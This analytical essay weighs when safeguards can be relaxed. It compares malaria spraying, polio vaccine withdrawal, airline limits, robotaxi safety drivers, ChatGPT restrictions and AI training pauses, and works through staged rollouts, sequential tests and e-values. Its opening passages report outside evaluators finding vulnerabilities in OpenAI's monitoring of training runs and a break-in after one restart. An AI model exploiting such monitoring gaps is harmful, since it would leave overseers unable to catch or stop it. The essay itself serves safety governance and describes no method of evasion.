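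Companies object that outside evaluators might take secrets to rivals. In the OpenAI pilot, staff accompanied the two researchers on site and the researchers' devices never left the building, so the risk seems manageable. The bigger problem is that evaluators who depend on a company for access may hesitate to criticise it, especially if it controls what they publish. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, although they said they expected more transparency in future. In September Sam Altman promised evaluators access similar to what employees have, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities*.

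OpenAI has tightened some of its own rules in the meantime. It promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. When its monitors raise a severe alert, the staff on duty are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This is a good reversal trigger because it is specific and requires a pause when staff are in doubt. It will stop some harmless runs, but those can usually resume within hours. The safety reviews that OpenAI announced in November could provide a similar safeguard for restarts if OpenAI publishes the criteria a model must meet and lets someone else check whether the model meets them.

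## What the cases share, where they differ, and the decision rules they support

In all seven cases, someone with encouraging but incomplete evidence had to decide whether to relax a safeguard.

| Safeguard | Evidence for relaxing it | Main weakness of the evidence | Staged? | How fast harm would show | Could protection return? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spraying against malaria in Sri Lanka | 17 cases in 1963 | Spraying was keeping the count low | No | First cases in months, large outbreaks in about four years | Slowly, because the government had disbanded many teams | 538,000 cases in 1969 |
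| 60-minute limit for twin-engine airliners | Engine shutdown rates | Too few shutdowns to reveal shared causes | Yes, over more than 30 years | Shutdowns within weeks | Yes, for one airline or aircraft type | Good safety record so far |
| Type 2 oral polio vaccine | No wild type 2 virus since 1999 | Poor surveillance, and outbreaks stopped while the vaccine was still in use | No, 155 countries within two weeks | Two to five years | Only with a live vaccine that could start new outbreaks | Over 3,300 children paralysed by April 2024 |
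| Safety drivers in self-driving cars | Crash records | Drivers hid software errors, and most fleets had driven too few miles | Usually | Minor crashes in days, death rates after hundreds of millions of miles | Yes, within days | A pedestrian killed at Uber, Cruise suspended, good results at Waymo |
| ChatGPT's mental-health and adult-content restrictions | Graded replies and user ratings | OpenAI saw the replies but rarely their effects | Planned by age group | Days to months, if OpenAI learns of it at all | Yes, in about a day | One update withdrawn, adult mode on hold |
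| Biological-misuse safeguards | Capability tests and a trial with 153 novices | Trial too small, models too old | Yes, approved organisations first | Perhaps not until an attack | Yes, but too late to stop that attack | Kept for the public, loosened for approved users |
| Pauses in AI training | Replayed incidents and attack tests | Tests built from known failures | Partly | Days to weeks | Yes, within hours | A break-in after one restart, too early to judge the latest |

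Only aviation had a metric that the safeguard barely affected. In the other cases, much of the evidence came from conditions that relaxing the safeguard would change. The cases also differ in how long a mistake can last. An airline regulator or a robotaxi company can notice a problem and restore protection within days or weeks, so it can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a vaccination programme, where a problem may take years to appear.

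Cases like these become well known because of how they turned out, so they can't show how often relaxation fails. Suppose regulators relax 100 safeguards and five of those decisions end badly. If writers describe all five failures and only five of the 95 successes, half the published cases will be failures. A bad outcome also doesn't prove that a decision was wrong. If a 3% risk was worth taking, about three in 100 such decisions will still go badly.

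### Who has to prove what

One side of the argument over standards of proof wants anyone who relaxes a safeguard to show first that doing so is safe. Feng and colleagues' certification procedure takes this approach, as does the 1998 Wingspread Declaration, in which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists placed the burden of proof on the proponent of a risky activity. The other side wants the choice with the lower expected loss, counting the harm done by needless protection, and uses the 1/L rule as its threshold.

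The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that nobody can choose a standard of proof on scientific grounds alone. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

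Critics replied that scientists should report the probability of a hypothesis and let others decide whether to act on it. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. His answer proves less than he wanted, because a scientist can report a range and explain how it would change under other assumptions. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

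Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Heather Douglas points out in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists take such risks long before they reach a conclusion. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Pathologists have examined the rat liver slides from that study at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. In the 1990 review, which the paper industry requested, seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify the growths, so they took majority votes. Their count led Maine to relax its dioxin rule.

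A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will raise few false alarms but miss more cancers. Douglas argues that pathologists should weigh those consequences when they are unsure how to read a slide, though this does not entitle them to see whatever result they want. She supports hiding from them which animals received which dose, but at the two higher doses they could tell the dose from other liver damage.

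The laboratory could reduce the problem by publishing two counts, one with the borderline growths and one without. Regulators would then make most of the value judgement, although someone would still have to decide which growths were borderline. Definitions can contain similar judgements that are easy to miss, as in Tesla's definition of a "notable" incident or GPEI's definition of a "persistent" outbreak.

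Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, makes another argument against the strict burden of proof. He argues that a rule forbidding any step that might cause harm until someone proves it safe "leads in no direction at all", because doing nothing also creates risks. Such a rule would have forbidden GPEI both to withdraw the type 2 polio vaccine and to keep using it, since either could paralyse children.

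In practice, people escape this paralysis by treating the current situation as the safe choice. Sunstein attributes this partly to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than missing out on an equal gain. On that account, people will tend to keep safeguards too long, because an accident after removal feels like a loss, while giving up the benefits of removal feels like only a missed gain. Companies that pay for a safeguard and would suffer little of the harm have an incentive to remove it too soon.

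Sunstein accepts that even a small chance of disaster can justify precautions, much as it justifies buying insurance. His objection is also weaker against milder rules, such as the one in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection.

Neither side should accept a clean result from a test that was too small to find the danger, and both want stronger evidence when the harm would be worse. When L is very large, even the cost calculation requires something close to proof. The two sides differ most when nobody can get good evidence, for example because a large enough trial of biological uplift is impractical. A strict burden of proof then keeps the safeguard in place indefinitely, while the cost calculation allows a decision on weaker evidence.

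Weighing harms against benefits is the better general guide because it can show when a safeguard does more harm than good. But it depends on an honest estimate of L. A strict burden of proof makes sense when the harm would be irreversible and the person deciding would benefit from relaxing the safeguard, since that person is likely to underestimate L.

### A staged relaxation, worked through

Suppose a company wants to remove a safeguard from an online service. It would accept one harm per 100,000 uses, and it fears that the true rate is ten times that. It begins by removing the safeguard for 30,000 uses. It should expect 0.3 harms in this stage at the acceptable rate and three at the feared rate. If harms are independent, the chance of seeing exactly k harms when m are expected is

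e^(−m) × m^k / k!

The company has to decide in advance how many harms would make it stop.

| Rule for the first 30,000 uses | Chance of stopping an acceptable service | Chance of passing a service at the feared rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first harm | 26% | 5% |
| Stop at the second harm | 4% | 20% |
| Stop at the second harm, but after exactly one, run 30,000 more uses and stop if there is another | 9% | 6% |

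Stopping at the first harm has a 26% false-alarm rate and misses the feared rate 5% of the time. Waiting for the second harm cuts false alarms to about 4% but raises misses to 20%. If the two rates are equally likely beforehand, stopping at the first harm is better when a wrong relaxation is more than about 1.5 times as bad as a needless safeguard. If the feared rate has only a 10% chance of being true, that threshold rises to about 13 times.

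The rule with an extension does well because a single harm is poor evidence either way. It would occur in 22% of acceptable services and 15% of dangerous ones, so its likelihood ratio is about 0.67, which slightly favours the acceptable rate. The people who deal with the harm should still investigate its cause, as the FAA does after significant engine failures, because one accident can expose a fault that is bound to recur.

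If the service passes the small first stage, the company might allow 300,000 uses. It would expect three harms at the acceptable rate and 30 at the feared rate. If it stopped at the tenth harm, it would halt an acceptable service about 0.1% of the time and almost never miss a dangerous one. But a dangerous service would cause ten harms before the company stopped it. The first stage gives the company a good chance of catching a dangerous service after only one or two harms.

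### When staging fails

Staging works badly when harm is slow to appear. If only one in ten harms were detected before the company reviewed the first stage, a service at the feared rate would show no harm 74% of the time, and an acceptable one 97% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a clean stage would be 0.76, compared with 0.07 if every harm were visible. GPEI had this problem in its first two years without the type 2 vaccine.

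A company can wait longer between stages or track an early sign of harm. The sign has to be closely linked to the harm, as engine shutdowns were and ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings were not.

Staging also limits how many harms occur but not how severe each one is. If a single failure could release a pathogen, stopping at the first harm is too late. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of harms that keep spreading by themselves, as vaccine-derived polio did. In such cases, testers need evidence from simulations, controlled laboratories or harmless precursor events before they expose anyone.

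A small first stage may also differ from what follows, as Sri Lanka's wet zone differed from its dry zone. Even a random sample of users can contain too few people from the group most at risk. If that group accounts for 1% of all uses, a stage of 30,000 uses includes only 300 by its members. If no harm occurs in those 300, the 95% upper bound on the group's harm rate is still 1%, which is 1,000 times the company's acceptable average. The company could deliberately include more people from that group, with extra supervision, or keep the safeguard for them until it knows more.

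### Testing again until the system passes

If a dangerous system passes a test by luck 20% of the time, five independent attempts will produce at least one pass

1 − 0.8^5 = 67%

of the time. A developer that publishes only the pass would leave readers thinking the chance of a miss was 20%. To keep the overall chance at 20% over five attempts, the developer would need a test that a dangerous system passes only about 4.4% of the time.

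Retesting after a repair is reasonable because the repaired system may be safer than the one that failed. But if the repair did nothing, the new test is another chance to pass by luck, and the developer may not know whether the repair worked. Outsiders can judge a pass properly only if they know how many attempts came before it and what changed between attempts.

A similar error occurs when people repeatedly check the results of one long test and stop as soon as the results look good. If researchers check a clinical trial five times at equal intervals and declare success if any result is significant at the 5% level, a useless treatment has about a 14% chance of being declared a success. In a safety test, the equivalent mistake is to certify a dangerous system as safe.

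Group-sequential designs prevent this by planning the checks in advance and making each one stricter than a single test would be. With five checks, researchers can use a significance level of about 1.6% each time, which keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. Or they can demand extremely strong evidence at the first check and relax the significance level to about 4% by the last. Drug regulators already use such rules. ICH's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), an international draft guideline, allows researchers to change an ongoing trial in ways they planned beforehand. pharmaphorum's *On the ICH E20 draft guideline (2025) for adaptive clinical trials* explains that they must also control the chance of a false positive.

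### Tests that allow constant checking

Someone running a chatbot or a fleet of cars gets new data all the time and may not want to wait for scheduled checks. An anytime-valid test keeps its stated error rate however often people look at the data and whenever they stop. Many of these tests use e-values. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains an e-value as a bettor's winnings from betting against a hypothesis in a game that would be fair if the hypothesis were true.

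In the staged example, a bettor starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the service causes harm at the feared rate of one per 10,000 uses. Each use without harm multiplies the money by about 1.00009, and each harm cuts it to a tenth. These multipliers come from the likelihood ratio, inverted so that evidence of safety increases the money. If the feared rate is true, then by Ville's inequality the money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The company can therefore check after every use and relax the safeguard when the money reaches $20, with no more than a 5% chance of passing a service that causes harm at the feared rate.

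Reaching $20 would take about 33,300 uses without harm, compared with about 30,000 for a fixed-length test with the same chance of a miss. Each harm adds about 25,600 uses. An acceptable service would need about 45,000 uses on average. The test is somewhat longer, but the company can check the results whenever it likes.

A second bettor can provide a reversal trigger by betting against the hypothesis that the service is acceptable. This bettor's money grows tenfold with each harm and shrinks slightly with each clean use. The reversal is triggered when the money reaches $20, which happens if the second harm comes within the first 17,900 uses or the third within 43,500. An acceptable service has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering a reversal, however long it runs.

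After a long clean record, however, the second bettor would be nearly broke. If a faulty update made the service dangerous after 100,000 clean uses, it would take six harms to trigger the alarm. The company should therefore start a new bet with each major update, even though each new bet adds a small chance of a false alarm.

Companies often have several measures of harm, such as user complaints and automated flags. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) points out that averaging the e-values from several measures gives another valid e-value, even if the measures are related. Ordinary significance tests need corrections when several related measures are used.

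Group-sequential rules are still better for some decisions. In the simulated trials in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026), they were more likely than e-values to detect a real effect, except under continuous monitoring, where e-values did better. Group-sequential rules would therefore suit a vaccination programme that reviews its data every few months, while e-values would suit a chatbot with millions of daily conversations. The difference is mostly practical, since *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that the main tools of the two approaches are formally equivalent.

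*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) adapts the idea to language models that keep learning while in use. Its motivating example is a hospital's medical chatbot, whose answers may fail an automatic check no more than 5% of the time. The system releases an answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold that an e-value test has certified. In experiments across eight sets of specialist questions, it was the only one of ten methods that kept its error guarantee without refusing every question. Certification time grows with the inverse square of the margin between the model's error rate and its limit, so halving that margin roughly quadruples the time.

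The guarantee covers only errors that the automatic check can detect. If the check looks at drug doses but not at advice about suicide, the hospital learns nothing about how often that advice is bad. These methods are also new to AI governance. In April 2026, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* reported that nobody had yet used them to assess whether governance evidence was sufficient.

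### Why early results look too good

A valid stopping rule limits how often researchers make the wrong decision, but it does not make the measured effect accurate, because a trial is most likely to stop when its results happen to be unusually good.

*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same questions that had not. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If the other trials showed a 20% reduction in the risk of heart attack, for example, the stopped trials would typically show a reduction of about 43%. The large differences came from stopped trials with fewer than 500 events (such as deaths or heart attacks). Once the team accounted for the number of events, having a formal stopping rule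 made no clear difference to the gap.

Goodman, Berry and Wittes (2010) strongly criticized the study in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, arguing that its comparison sorted trials by their results. Trials that stop early have unusually good results, so they look better than the rest. The critics thought they should be compared with all the trials together. When Bassler and colleagues made that comparison, the ratio was 0.85, a smaller but still noticeable exaggeration. Some of the critics had a financial interest in adaptive trials, but their point about sorting is sound, and the original ratio of 0.71 is probably too pessimistic.

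Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming, who also wrote to the journal, accepted that early stopping exaggerates benefits but said that statisticians can correct for it. They thought the exaggeration should have little influence on whether to stop a trial when a treatment is clearly saving lives. Similarly, a company can be right to relax a safeguard even if its estimate of the harm rate is too low. In the betting example, about 72% of acceptable services would pass by completing 33,300 uses without a harm. The company would then have measured a harm rate of zero when the true rate was one in 100,000. It would be correct to relax the safeguard, but mistaken to use that zero to plan staffing or set the next safety standard.

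### When more data are worth the wait

More evidence is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that removing a safeguard is dangerous. A wrong removal would cost $100 million and keeping a needless safeguard would cost $10 million, so L is 10. Removal is worthwhile only if the odds of danger are below 1 to 10, and here they are slightly higher, at 1 to 9. The company can also run a test like the first stage above, with simulated users so that nobody gets hurt, and stop at the first harm.

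| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Remove the safeguard now | 10% × $100 million = $10 million |
| Keep it for good | 90% × $10 million = $9 million |
| Test, then remove it only after a pass | (10% × 5% × $100 million) + (90% × 26% × $10 million) = $2.8 million, plus the cost of testing and delay |

The test is worth up to $6.2 million, the difference between the last two rows. If testing and delay cost more than that, the company should keep the safeguard without testing.

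A second test would be worth much less. After a pass on the first test, the probability of danger is about 0.7%. If the company repeated the test and saw at least one harm, the odds of danger would rise only to about 1 to 37, still low enough to justify removing the safeguard. A second test that reported only "pass" or "fail" would therefore be worth nothing. If the testers reported the number of harms, three or more would change the decision, which would make the second test worth about $400,000.

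Preparing to restore the safeguard can be worth more than testing. Suppose the company could detect a mistake and restore the safeguard quickly enough to cut the cost of the mistake from $100 million to $10 million. Removing the safeguard immediately would then cost an expected $1 million. This works for a robotaxi company that can put its safety drivers back the next day, but not when harm stays hidden for years.

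### A checklist for relaxing a safeguard

1. Fix the criteria before seeing the results. They should define the harm, the number of trials, the pass mark and the number of attempts, and say what happens if the test is inconclusive. The FAA published numerical limits on engine shutdowns. GPEI also set conditions, but went ahead without meeting them all. The criteria should also specify what result would end the safeguard, which Anthropic did not do for Claude Opus 4.

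2. Have someone independent judge the evidence. OpenAI decided for itself when to restart training, and outside reviewers later found gaps in the monitoring system. The judge needs access to failed tests as well as successful ones, and should have to justify delays as well as approvals, since a judge who gets blamed only for accidents will rarely approve anything. The judge also has to understand the evidence. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that time pressure and AI-written documents can produce a convincing safety case that the decision-maker doesn't really understand. They propose asking that person to explain the case, predict how the system will behave and say what would change their mind. They have worked out such questions for two scenarios but not yet tried them on decision-makers.

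3. Keep surveillance going, and check that it works. Sri Lanka reduced its ability to find malaria at about the time it most needed early warning. An AI company can plant known examples of harmful behaviour among ordinary records and see what share its monitors catch. If the share falls, a low count of incidents is no longer reassuring. Surveillance should last at least as long as harm might take to appear, which for polio meant several years.

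4. Choose reversal triggers, and decide who must act on them. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts is a good model. A trigger also has to suit the amount of data. For a small airline, one engine shutdown should prompt an investigation, not an automatic withdrawal of approval.

5. Test the way back before relaxing anything. GPEI had a stockpile of type 2 vaccine but could not rely on it when outbreaks grew. A rehearsal can reveal some weaknesses of a fallback while the original safeguard is still in place. A robotaxi company could recall safety drivers to one city and time how long it takes, and a health ministry could send its spraying teams to a district at short notice. The people and supplies needed for this have to stay available until the surveillance period ends, so their cost belongs in the decision to relax.
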